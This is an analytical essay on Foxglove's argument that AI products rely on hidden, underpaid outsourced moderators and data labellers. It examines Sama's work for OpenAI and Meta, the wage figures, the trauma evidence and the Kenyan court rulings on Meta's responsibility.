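# Foxglove's arguments about hidden human labour in AI supply chains

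## Foxglove and the work it writes about

Foxglove is a British non-profit organisation that supports legal cases against large technology companies and governments, and campaigns publicly alongside them. Soon after its founding in 2019, it began working with content moderators, the people who check social media posts against a platform's rules. In 2023 it extended its argument to workers who prepare data for artificial intelligence. Foxglove holds that products such as Facebook and ChatGPT depend on a large workforce that users do not see and that the technology companies mostly do not employ. It argues that those companies must be held accountable for these workers' welfare.

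### The organisation

Foxglove is a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community. Two of its three founders, Martha Dark and the lawyer Cori Crider, came from the human rights organisation Reprieve, and the third, Rosa Curling, came from the law firm Leigh Day, as Wicker (2023) recounts in *You can't outsource responsibility*. Older articles call Crider a director, but she held that post only for the first five years, according to Foxglove's *Cori Crider*, and is now a senior fellow at Open Markets and FutureTech, where she works on digital markets. Dark is a director and runs Foxglove's campaigns and daily business, according to its *Martha Dark, Director*.

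Foxglove's *Who We Are* lists its methods as litigation, campaigning and communication. In court, Foxglove often works through a local firm. For instance, the Kenyan practice Nzili & Sumbi Advocates brought a dismissed Facebook moderator's case in partnership with it. Foxglove also publicises its cases, so much of what it publishes is advocacy for one side of an ongoing dispute, and some of it repeats allegations on which no court has yet ruled. Foxglove chose labour law deliberately. Curling told Wicker that other campaigners had challenged the technology companies over privacy, but on working conditions, "bluntly, no one was suing them".

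Foxglove also litigates over data centres, presses competition regulators to act against Google, and has brought cases defending patients' choice over the use of NHS data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Cori Crider*.

### Moderation and labelling

Content moderation means reviewing posts, images, video or text against a platform's rules and removing or restricting what breaks them. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer on Facebook and Instagram works through a queue of posts and judges whether each one should stay up. Software does much of the sorting beforehand. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person.

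Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching categories or judgements to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A labeller may mark which figures in a street scene are cyclists and which are pedestrians, or rank a chatbot's answers from best to worst. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains where this work is used in building a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model first learns from a huge amount of unlabelled text. The developer then trains it on labelled examples of right and wrong responses, and later trains it further using people's rankings of its answers.

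A moderator and a labeller may read the same violent passage and make the same judgement about it. The jobs differ in what the company then does with that judgement.

### From one label to a safety filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the scheme behind OpenAI's own moderation tool, which divides violence into three grades. V2 is extremely graphic violence, V1 covers threats and support for violence, and V0 is a neutral depiction in context, which counts as acceptable. A piece of fiction in which a gang beats a man and the narrator dwells on his injuries would go under V2. A sober news report of the same beating would presumably be V0, so a worker has to read closely to tell which grade applies.

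Harmful text is rare in ordinary use. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. To find enough of it, OpenAI runs an earlier version of the classifier over a large batch of real traffic and sends labellers a mix of random passages, passages that score high for a category of harm, and passages that score close to 0.5, where the model is least certain. For rare categories, this method found up to 22 times as many harmful samples. As a result, the labellers' queue must be much nastier than the traffic it comes from.

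External annotators apply the labels and OpenAI's own auditors check them. Simple agreement between the two groups would be a poor test, because an annotator who marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time and would find nothing. The auditors instead take, for each category, ten samples that annotators marked as harmful and ten to which the model gives a probability above 50%. From these they calculate an F1 score:

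F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of the annotators' "harmful" labels that the auditors uphold, and R is recall, the share of truly harmful samples that the annotators caught. As a second check, OpenAI splits the labelled data in two, trains a model on each half and uses each model to score the other half. Auditors then inspect a random portion of the samples whose score and label conflict. If more than 30% of the inspected labels are wrong, people relabel all the samples in conflict.

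The classifier learns from thousands of such labels to estimate the probability that a new text falls into each of eight categories. Training compares the model's estimates with the human labels and adjusts the model to shrink the gap. The model learns what counts as graphic violence from the labels, not from a written rule. OpenAI supplemented the labels with machine-written text. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But performance fell when Markov and colleagues mixed in a large quantity of noisy synthetic data.

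A developer can use the finished classifier in two ways. It can score each chatbot reply before the user sees it, so that the developer can block replies above a chosen threshold. It can also identify violent or sexual text in a training dataset, so that the developer can remove it before training the next model. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI sought labels from Kenya for a detector with both uses, and OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to such a tool. That detector may not be the classifier that Markov and colleagues built, but it uses the same kind of method.

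If the gang passage were posted on Facebook and a moderator found that it broke the rules, the post would come down, its author might appeal, and the matter could end there. The decision becomes training data only when the platform records it and feeds it to the model that screens later posts. Meta does this routinely. King and Gotimer (2020) wrote in *How We Review Content* that Facebook's AI "relies on a large amount of training data" from its reviewers' work, and by November 2024 Meta said it used every reviewer decision in this way. Meta concedes, however, that when reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of their decisions were not much use for improving the software.

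Moderators are thus part of the supply chain for the AI that polices Facebook and Instagram. Nothing in Meta's account suggests that their decisions also train chatbots, so a claim that "AI" depends on moderators should specify which AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, announces a phased move to AI-first enforcement, in which people will continue to train the models and make the most difficult decisions.

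### Sama and its contracts

Much of Foxglove's writing on both kinds of work concerns one outsourcing firm, Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and had a large office in Nairobi. Sama now stands accused of exploitation, but it began as a non-profit meant to help poor people. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as Samasource, from a Sanskrit word for "equal" or "fair", because she believed that steady paid work would help them more than aid programmes. The company was to offer "microwork", small digital tasks such as transcribing audio that people could do without advanced skills. This business model, in which a firm hires disadvantaged people and sells their labour to ordinary commercial clients, became known as impact sourcing. Sama later became a for-profit company and continued to describe itself as a supplier of "ethical AI".

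Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, trace this history and find a conflict inside the model. They interviewed workers and managers at three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda. They argue that clients can move annotation work across the world for a small saving, so a supplier that offers higher wages or longer contracts becomes less competitive. Sama made numerous changes after seeing their preliminary results, but they still conclude that lasting improvement needs pressure from outside the supplier, whether from clients, regulators or organised workers. If they are right, that gives some support to Foxglove's habit of looking past the supplier to the client.

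Evidence about pay or trauma under one of Sama's contracts does not automatically hold for another, though people often confuse them. For Facebook, Sama's Nairobi office did most of the content moderation for Africa, as Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. Sama gave up that work in March 2023. For OpenAI, other Sama employees labelled passages of text between November 2021 and March 2022, and they did not remove posts. Sama also labelled AI data for Meta, and continued to do so after it left moderation, until Meta ended the contract in April 2026 and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies, as WHIO reported. Sama is now liquidating and blames the lawsuits against it, according to Perrigo (2026) in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

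### From Dublin to ChatGPT

Foxglove came to the subject through Facebook's moderators in Ireland. It backed a group preparing to sue there because Facebook's Irish hub sets policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Foxglove described the action as the first in the European Union over Facebook's treatment of moderators, and hoped it would force the company to compensate people and disclose more about the work. Chris Gray, one of the moderators it assisted, had reviewed Facebook posts as an employee of the recruitment firm CPL. In December 2019 he sued both companies in the High Court in Dublin. The Kenyan moderators' later cases also named both the outsourcing firm and the client company as defendants.

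In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action that Selena Scola, a former moderator, had begun in California in 2018. More than 11,000 people qualified for at least $1,000 each, and those with a diagnosis such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) could receive more, potentially up to $50,000. Crider called these "fairly paltry sums" in The Irish Times' *Facebook: US settlement for moderators does not apply to Irish cases*. Divided equally, the fund came to less than $4,750 per person before costs. Crider wanted an individual medical assessment for each moderator and expected the Irish courts to provide one. Facebook replied that its moderators already had counsellors, round-the-clock on-site support and access to private health care. The Californian court gave final approval in July 2021 to terms that also required workplace changes, according to PR Newswire's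 *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021).

Crider thought the settlement was too small but useful because it helped to "bust the myth" that Facebook had nothing to do with its moderation sites. But a company can pay to end a case without any court deciding what it owed to whom, so the settlement is better evidence of Facebook's practical involvement than of its legal duty.

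The remark about the myth comes from Crider's July 2020 article *Why I'm so keen to talk to Facebook content moderators*, which contains nearly all of Foxglove's later argument. Crider wrote that the technology giants rely on "mountains of human labour", that moderators' work is "still almost invisible" and can cause long-term mental harm, and that platforms outsource it to avoid responsibility. As evidence of the danger, Crider reported that Accenture, another of Facebook's contractors, had been asking moderators to sign an acknowledgement that the job could give them PTSD. The article hardly touches on AI. It compares moderators with Deliveroo's drivers and Amazon's warehouse packers, as people whose labour is hidden behind a smooth interface.

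Foxglove's work extended to AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, largely through the workers themselves. In May 2023, 150 moderators met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. Richard Mathenge, who had led a Sama team on the ChatGPT project, supported the union. He speaks in Mozilla's podcast *The Humans in the Machine*, for which Foxglove shared recordings of the meeting. That July, people who had worked on ChatGPT petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama, with Foxglove's backing. *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) called them content moderators, although their work had been labelling. In a statement that appeared in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, Dark said that ChatGPT, "like Facebook before it", owed its success to "an army of hidden and underpaid people".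 The comparison is fair with regard to the material and the outsourcing, but it overlooks the technical difference between moderating a platform every day and labelling text once to train a filter.

### The argument in four premises

Foxglove has made its case piecemeal, in articles, interviews and statements about particular lawsuits. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. **AI depends on this labour.** Companies need the judgements of moderators and labellers to keep platforms usable and to make chatbots fit for the public.
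2. **The labour is concealed.** Outsourcing, non-disclosure agreements and the image of automation keep these workers out of users' sight.
3. **The work harms people.** Constant exposure to violence and abuse, under demanding targets and with too little medical care, causes lasting psychological injury.
4. **The client company is responsible.** Meta or OpenAI cannot pass its duties to these workers on to an outsourcing firm. Dependence, concealment and harm do not establish this on their own, since a company may rely on injured workers and still deny that it employs them, as Meta did in Kenya. Foxglove fills the gap with a claim about control: Meta's software, Curling told Wicker, sets the moderators' "entire working conditions".

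## The claim that AI depends on workers kept out of sight

In July 2023, Martha Dark told ITWeb Africa that ChatGPT's success "is built on an army of hidden and underpaid people". Her statement makes several claims that need separate evidence. "Built on" means that OpenAI needed these people. Whether they are "hidden" depends on what the public, and the workers themselves, can find out about the arrangement. Whether they are "underpaid" depends on the standard used, such as the legal minimum, the cost of living or the price that OpenAI paid for the work.

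### What OpenAI bought from Sama

GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks, because it was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. According to Perrigo, hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. OpenAI chose to build its detector instead. From November 2021, it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, bestiality, torture and suicide in graphic detail. Around three dozen workers labelled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

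OpenAI had signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, enough for 16,000 hours of work at the agreed fee of $12.50 an hour. Three dozen people working 45 hours a week would have worked those hours in ten weeks, so some presumably spent only part of their time on the project. OpenAI never paid the full amount because Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022, eight months early.

The companies and the workers explain the early end differently. Sama blames a separate pilot in February 2022, in which it collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama says that OpenAI asked for some illegal categories only after the work had begun, and that its own East African staff objected. One billing document lists 1,400 images, some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, and said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened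 them. But four workers told Perrigo that their managers attributed the early end to TIME's exposé that month of Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations fit that timing. The workers were not simply relieved, because most moved to projects without the bonus for explicit content and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

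OpenAI confirmed that the labels helped to build a detector that became part of ChatGPT, so on this point Dark is right. The contract was short and small, but that does not rule out a large effect on the product, because a classifier applies what it learned from each label to every later conversation. However, Perrigo could not establish whether other firms also labelled text for the detector, and OpenAI could probably have hired a different supplier. The case therefore shows that ChatGPT's safety filter needed human judgement, but not that ChatGPT needed these particular people. The word "army" also overstates the size of a group of three dozen.

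### The petition and the replies

Four former Sama workers, Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, brought the petition to Kenya's parliament on behalf of their team. Musau reports that they said Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that did not properly describe the job. They said they had to read material including accounts of necrophilia, incest, rape and the abuse of children. They also said they had received no psychosocial support, had developed conditions such as PTSD, depression and insomnia, and were already ill when Sama sent them home. They asked for an investigation and for laws to regulate such outsourcing.

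Other testimony contradicts the petition's claim that the workers had no support. The four employees Perrigo interviewed said they could see counsellors, but that the sessions were rare and unhelpful because managers wanted more output. Mathenge himself, in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, described a counsellor who seemed unqualified and asked questions like "What is your name?" Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. The petition probably overstates a real complaint that the support was poor.

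Sama and its workers also disagree about workload. Sama told Perrigo that workers had to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift. Three employees said the number was between 150 and 250, and Mathenge later spoke of 250 to 350 pages a day (Wangari, 2024, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). A nine-hour shift allows nearly eight minutes per passage for 70 passages, but only about two for 250. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long.

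OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that this was "challenging work", that the annotators' efforts had been "immensely valuable", and that it set its own ethical and wellness standards for them. It did not answer the petitioners' specific claims about the annotators' health. It had earlier told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit material and let workers refuse tasks without penalty. Sama told Wangari that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". That statement fits the image collection better than the text labelling, which ran for about four months under signed contracts. Neither company denies that the labelling took place or that it was useful.

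### The pay, hour by hour

In January 2023 Sama defended its wages by giving a monthly range of 26,600 to 40,000 Kenyan shillings, or $210 to $323, which it called more than double the minimum wage. The statement appears in Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI*. Converting it to an hourly rate requires the hours. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, obtained contracts in which Sama set a 45-hour week for moderators, and five of the ChatGPT labellers' nine-hour shifts give the same total. Over a year this averages

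45 × 52 / 12 = 195 hours a month,

so Sama's range comes to between $1.08 and $1.66 an hour.

Perrigo reviewed payslips and reported that the most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. Their basic salary was $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. Over a 195-hour month, that comes to $1.23 an hour, so Perrigo's lower figure probably assumes a month of four working weeks, which gives $1.33. Kantrowitz (2023), in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, put the pay below $1, while a former Sama worker told CBS News that it was $1.50 to $2 before tax.

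Kenya has no single minimum wage. DW explains that the rate depends on the job, skill level and location. The minimum for a domestic worker in Nairobi was about $117 a month during the OpenAI work and rose to $131 in May 2022, after that work had ended. Kenya Law's *The Regulation of Wages (General) Order, 1982* adds 15% for housing and, for overtime, treats an hour's pay as at least 1/225 of the monthly wage. On that basis, the domestic worker's minimum was about $0.60 an hour. Perrigo gives an hourly minimum of $1.52 for a receptionist in Nairobi.

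| Rate | US dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Sama's general monthly range, over 195 hours | 1.08–1.66 |
| Junior labellers' take-home pay (Perrigo) | 1.32–1.44 |
| Quality analysts' take-home pay (Perrigo) | up to 2.00 |
| Take-home pay on the OpenAI project, according to Sama | 1.46–3.74 |
| Minimum wage, domestic worker in Nairobi, with housing | about 0.60 |
| Minimum wage, receptionist in Nairobi | 1.52 |
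| OpenAI's fee to Sama | 12.50 |

Sama's defence therefore depends on the job used for comparison. A junior labeller took home more than twice the minimum wage for a domestic worker, but 5% to 13% less than the minimum for a receptionist, and labellers' work of reading and classifying text is closer to office work. Part of that shortfall is due to tax, since take-home pay is counted after tax and minimum wages before it.

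The $12.50 an hour that OpenAI agreed to pay was roughly six to nine times what the workers took home, and a junior labeller received only about 11% of it. Sama says the fee also paid for infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the difference was not all profit.

The best evidence on the cost of living comes from a later period. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers, found that Sama's annotators in Kenya and Uganda earned more than the statutory minimum but less than independent estimates of a living wage. Sama had raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month in August 2025, or about $1.22 an hour for 195 hours' work. Sama said it followed a standard method for calculating a living wage, but its calculation left dependants out of the cost of food.

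Fairwork gave Sama 3 out of 10, down from 5 in 2023, partly because it could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of 24 earlier commitments. The score warrants some caution because Sama refused access to its sites and would not approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork relied on 32 workers whom it found through unions, other contacts and a public call. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked enough evidence to award it. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* reports that most of the Kenyan data workers surveyed earned the legal minimum and still could not cover their costs. "Underpaid" is thus a fair description if the standard is what a household needs, but a claim that Sama broke minimum wage law would be much harder to defend.

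### Job titles, secrecy and unnamed clients

Foxglove's claim of concealment rested at first on what workers told journalists and lawyers. Tighanimine and colleagues found a way to obtain the employers' own documents using the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They argued that the law also protects workers in Africa whose employers move their data into or out of Europe. Between November 2024 and March 2025, three moderators sent requests to Teleperformance, formerly Majorel, and two sent them to Sama. Both firms initially replied that Kenyan law applied. After repeated requests, four of the five received a contract or a letter of appointment, and the two at Sama also received their non-disclosure agreements.

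The documents were vague about the work. Teleperformance had hired one moderator as a "Swahili customer service representative grade A" after telling the person that the job would only involve translation. Sama's main contracts did not mention tasks. One worker's file contained a separate description of duties, which included helping "our community" and handling reports of abuse, but it did not contain the words "content moderation" or any warning about traumatic material. James Oyange, who moderated TikTok for Majorel, described a milder case to Wangari. He had applied to be a call-centre agent and did not know what content moderation was when he first heard of it at the interview.

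Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, and bound workers for five years after they left. Sama could also ask a court to order a former worker to stay silent. Moderators see strangers' private messages and pictures, so some confidentiality is necessary. But a clause broad enough to stop workers from discussing their hours or performance targets gives users no added protection.

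Five cases cannot establish how common such terms are, and Tighanimine and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, a companion study by Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), is broader. Researchers worked with the African Content Moderators Union for seven months, combining information from company websites with members' knowledge of firms that had changed their names or described the work as "call centre services". They identified 17 firms, with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and clients mainly in North America and Europe.

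The union then circulated an anonymous questionnaire, which 81 people answered. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements, 40 reported unclear job expectations and 52 reported a fear of reprisal for speaking up. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, and Kenya's average was $590.

These figures describe a particular group, as all but three respondents had worked as moderators, 67 were unemployed when they answered, and nearly all who gave a location lived in Kenya. Mathenge and Okinyi, two of the four petitioners, co-wrote both studies, so the studies are not fully independent confirmation of the petition. The map also has errors, such as an implausible 3,047,956 employees listed for one firm, Africashore. It is useful for seeing where outsourcing firms operate, but not for counting the people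 who do this work.

Clients also help to hide the supply chain. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms. Perrigo reported that after TIME's exposé of Sama's work for Facebook, a Lufthansa subsidiary had Sama remove evidence of their relationship from its website. Sama had good reason to advertise its clients, and claimed to have worked with a quarter of the Fortune 500, including Google, Microsoft and Walmart, according to Muldoon and colleagues. People who looked up Sama could therefore identify some of its clients, but ChatGPT users had no comparable way to learn about Sama.

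### What the glasses recorded

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant. Sama workers in Nairobi, who labelled footage from the glasses, said they had seen bank details and people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. They also said the software meant to blur faces did not work reliably, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. The privacy organisation NOYB said wearers often do not realise the camera is recording when they speak to the assistant.

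Meta said that people may review users' interactions with its AI but did not directly address how footage from its smart glasses had reached the annotators, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Shocking! Meta Ray-Ban AI Smart Glasses Users Are Being Watched*. American plaintiffs have since sued Meta over its claims that it designed the glasses for privacy and that users control their data, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations and that Meta ended the annotation contract.

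This is the clearest recent support for Foxglove's premise about concealment. The secrecy was not total, because Meta told users that human review was possible. But a general notice gives the wearer little reason to expect that a worker in Nairobi will watch a bedroom scene, and it does not reach the other person in the room. The concealment harmed the people in the footage and deprived the workers of recognition.

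### How much human labelling AI still needs

Researchers often support the claim that AI depends on data workers by citing a figure that data work takes up about 80% of the time spent on an AI project. Tighanimine and colleagues repeat the figure in 2026, but Muldoon and colleagues trace it to a 2019 report by the research firm Cognilytica, which predates ChatGPT. The figure covers collecting and checking data as well as labelling it. It is weak evidence about today's frontier models, which learn most of their language from unlabelled text.

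The work has also changed since Sama's contract with OpenAI. Developers now pay programmers, doctors and lawyers to write and grade answers that an ordinary labeller could not judge, and they use AI models to grade the answers of other models. These specialists are still data workers, although "underpaid" describes many of them less well. Feedback from AI models can replace human labels more completely, but someone has to check that the grading model is right. OpenAI found that curated synthetic examples improved its moderation classifier and noisy ones made it worse, which suggests why people remain involved. Content moderation has changed in a similar way. Majorel's chief executive in Kenya told Wangari in 2024 that AI handled most of the material and passed on only what it could not distinguish.

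Recent evidence shows that companies still buy a lot of human labelling. Fairwork counted more than 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda in 2025. They labelled and validated data and evaluated models, much of it for driverless cars, shops, farms and factories rather than chatbots. Tighanimine and colleagues list Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the clients of Scale AI, another large supplier of labelled data. None of these sources measures how many hours of human work go into a frontier model, or how much worse the model would be without them. The evidence therefore supports Dark's claim of dependence well for safety filters and for products such as Meta's glasses, but only loosely for AI as a whole.

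Even a developer that needs human labels can often replace the people who currently supply them. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them. Its clients could still buy labels from workers elsewhere.

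## The claim that technology companies are responsible for outsourced workers

Scale AI's unpaid workers in Kenya and Nigeria could pursue only a contractor that had left. Foxglove argues that workers in this position should be able to hold the client company responsible. To make that case, it must show that the work injures people and that the client owes them a duty. Most of the court evidence comes from people who moderated Facebook for Sama in Nairobi between 2019 and 2023, and much of it does not apply to data labellers.

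### Evidence of injury

Fasica Gebrekidan moderated posts in Amharic and Tigrinya during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Her affidavit appears in an interim ruling in the moderators' case, published by Kenya Law as *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). In it, she described daily videos of mutilated bodies and of people burning alive. When she first saw a killing on live video, she stood up and screamed without realising it. Afterwards she had nightmares and could not sleep.

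Another moderator, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, said she had to handle 500 to 1,000 posts a day, at an average of 60 seconds or less. Sama called this impossible because 1,000 posts would take about 16 hours. That calculation assumes an average of 60 seconds per post, which Lemma gave as a maximum. An eight-hour shift allows 58 seconds per post for 500 posts and 29 seconds for 1,000, so at least the lower figure is feasible. Sama also denied that it disciplined or dismissed moderators for working slowly.

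Sama told the court that moderators could blur images, mute videos or view them in black and white. It said they had a counselling session every two weeks, could ask for more at any time, and had insurance that covered mental health treatment. The moderators replied that blurring slowed them down and led to wrong decisions, for which they lost marks. They said the counsellors were not psychiatrists, and the outpatient limit of 50,000 shillings (less than $400) was too low to pay for psychiatric care.

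The best-known evidence of lasting injury is the diagnoses of PTSD, anxiety and depression in more than 140 former moderators. These come from medical reports that the moderators' lawyers filed in December 2024 in a 2023 case, though Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan* (2026) attributes them to a 2024 lawsuit. Dr Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed the 144 people who volunteered out of the 185 suing. He classed 81% of them as having severe PTSD.

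People who feel ill are more likely to sue and to volunteer for an assessment, so 81% is probably too high for the whole workforce. But selection cannot explain all of it. The figure represents about 117 people. Sama dismissed about 260 moderators, and if none of the others had severe PTSD, the rate would still be

117 / 260 = 45%.

This assumes that the diagnoses are right and that everyone assessed was among the 260.

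The cause is harder to establish because Kanyanya had no comparison group and no record of the moderators' health before they joined Sama. By the time of the assessments, the moderators had lost their jobs, many were foreigners whose right to stay in Kenya depended on those jobs, and some were refugees from wars. Any of these could contribute to PTSD, anxiety or depression. The moderators also stood to gain financially from a diagnosis. A comparison with Ethiopian refugees in Nairobi who had done other work would help to separate the effects. However, Sama told the court that wellness professionals had tested recruits' resilience before they began moderating, which counts against the idea that they arrived ill.

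Judge Byram Ongaya, who gave the interim ruling, accepted that moderation was "inherently hazardous" and had made some moderators ill. The medical letter he cited is weak support, because it linked one woman's insomnia to her changing shifts and did not mention graphic content. Ongaya also reasoned that Sama had acknowledged the hazard by providing counsellors. Providing them does suggest that Sama foresaw a risk, but Sama denied that the work had caused any illness. The work probably injured many of these moderators, though nobody has measured how much of their illness it caused. Kanyanya's figures do not cover people who labelled data.

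### From control to duty

Foxglove's argument for the client's responsibility runs as follows:

1. The client company sets the rules, tools, targets and budget for the work.
2. Whoever controls work in this way owes duties to the people who do it.
3. The client company therefore owes these workers duties, and a contract with an outsourcing firm does not remove them.

The moderators gave the court detailed evidence for the first step. They worked in SRT, a system Meta had designed. According to the moderators, SRT sent them each post, measured their speed and accuracy, and recorded their time away from the screen, including bathroom breaks. Sama's managers then copied the results onto payslips. Meta wrote the moderation policies and, the moderators said, funded their wages, including bonuses.

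Sama agreed that its staff used SRT and followed Meta's policies, but said this was unavoidable because the posts were on Meta's platforms. It said that its own managers tracked the work and that the moderators were under its control at all times. Its affidavit also states that Meta had contracted with Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the moderation, so the Kenyan company had no direct legal relationship with Meta. But the same affidavit states that the Kenyan company had itself entered into two contracts with Meta.

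Meta told the court that it was not the moderators' employer because they had written contracts with Sama. It also said that it had no influence over Sama's redundancies and was free to choose its suppliers. In public, Meta has said that its contracts require suppliers to provide counselling and health care. Specifying the workers' care more closely makes it harder for Meta to maintain that it isn't responsible for their conditions. But if courts treated such requirements as proof of employment, clients would have a reason to stop imposing them.

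The second step of the argument is the most open to challenge, because every large buyer controls some of what its suppliers do. A retailer that orders shirts may fix the design, price and delivery date without becoming the tailors' employer. Foxglove therefore needs evidence that Meta directed the work itself as well as specifying the result. If the moderators' account of SRT is accurate, Meta used it to act much more like a supervisor than a customer. Setting the budget is weaker evidence, because any customer does that.

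Foxglove (2023) suggested that the same reasoning could apply to TikTok and OpenAI. That would depend on the facts of each arrangement, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI monitored Sama's labellers minute by minute. OpenAI may still have had a moral duty to check how Sama would protect labellers from material that OpenAI knew was disturbing. That duty would rest on foreseeable harm, whether or not OpenAI was their employer.

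### Motaung and the 260 dismissals

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court in May 2022. He had lost his job after organising about 150 colleagues and trying to form a union, according to Foxglove's *The Facebook-Sama layoffs*. Nothias, a media scholar at New York University, writes that Motaung alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity. A month after he sued, lawyers for both companies asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press.

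On 10 January 2023, Sama told its moderators in Nairobi that it was closing the operation. It told staff that it wanted to concentrate on computer vision, which involves labelling images for AI, but told the local labour office that it had lost its service contracts. Sama postponed the last working day from February to the end of March. It first told staff that this would give them time to prepare, but later told the court that Meta had asked for the extension so that its new supplier could finish setting up.

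That supplier was Majorel. Foxglove published a message in which a recruiter wrote that Majorel would "not accept candidates from Sama, it's a strict no". The moderators allege that Meta gave this instruction in retaliation for Motaung's case and their own organising. Majorel replied that the claims rested on rumour and unverifiable documents, that other people were qualified for the work, and that it had no connection with Motaung. The message is good evidence that at least one recruiter was applying a ban, but it does not show who ordered it or why.

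In March 2023, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and the group later grew to about 185. They asked the court to stop the dismissals, and in June Judge Ongaya did so until trial.

### What the courts have decided

| Date | Case | Decision | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Motaung | Court keeps Meta in the case | Jurisdiction |
| April 2023 | Dismissed moderators | Court rejects Meta's objection to being sued in Kenya | Jurisdiction |
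| June 2023 | Dismissed moderators | Court halts the dismissals and calls Meta the principal employer | Interim relief |
| December 2023 | Dismissed moderators | Court declines to hold Meta in contempt | Enforcement |
| January 2024 | Motaung | Court allows Motaung to serve papers on Meta abroad | Procedure |
| September 2024 | Both | Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeal | Jurisdiction |

A court can rule that it has jurisdiction over a claim without deciding whether the claim is true. Meta argued that it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland and did no business in Kenya. Motaung's lawyers answered that Meta offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue from their use. Nothias reports that this argument helped persuade the judge.

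The June 2023 ruling went furthest towards Foxglove's position. Before granting an interim order, a Kenyan judge must find that the applicants' case will probably succeed and that, without the order, they would suffer harm that money cannot repair. If that harm is in doubt, the judge also weighs the inconvenience to each side. The Court of Appeal has said that judges should not conduct a "mini trial" at this stage.

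Ongaya held that the case passed these tests. Kenya's Employment Act also counts an employer's agent, foreman or manager as an employer, so he could treat Meta as the principal employer and Sama as a secondary one. In a passage quoted by Nairobi Law Monthly, he reasoned that Meta provided the work and the digital workspace, and exercised control "by imposing the operational requirements and standards of performance". He also treated Meta as the occupier of that workspace, which made it subject to workplace safety law. On the dismissals, he noted that redundancy requires the work to have become superfluous, whereas Meta still needed moderators.

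Ongaya ordered the companies to keep the moderators' contracts in force and to replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical and psychiatric care. Meta could give the work to Majorel only if the existing moderators kept their jobs. He also forbade Meta and Majorel to reject qualified applicants because they had worked for Sama. That order was not a finding that the companies had done so. He granted it partly because Majorel did not really contest it and because it only restated existing law.

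Foxglove acknowledged in 2023 that the ruling needed confirmation at trial. Many later accounts leave out this condition and report that Meta was the moderators' "true employer". Kenya Law notes that another court has since reviewed the ruling, which is another reason not to cite it as settled law.

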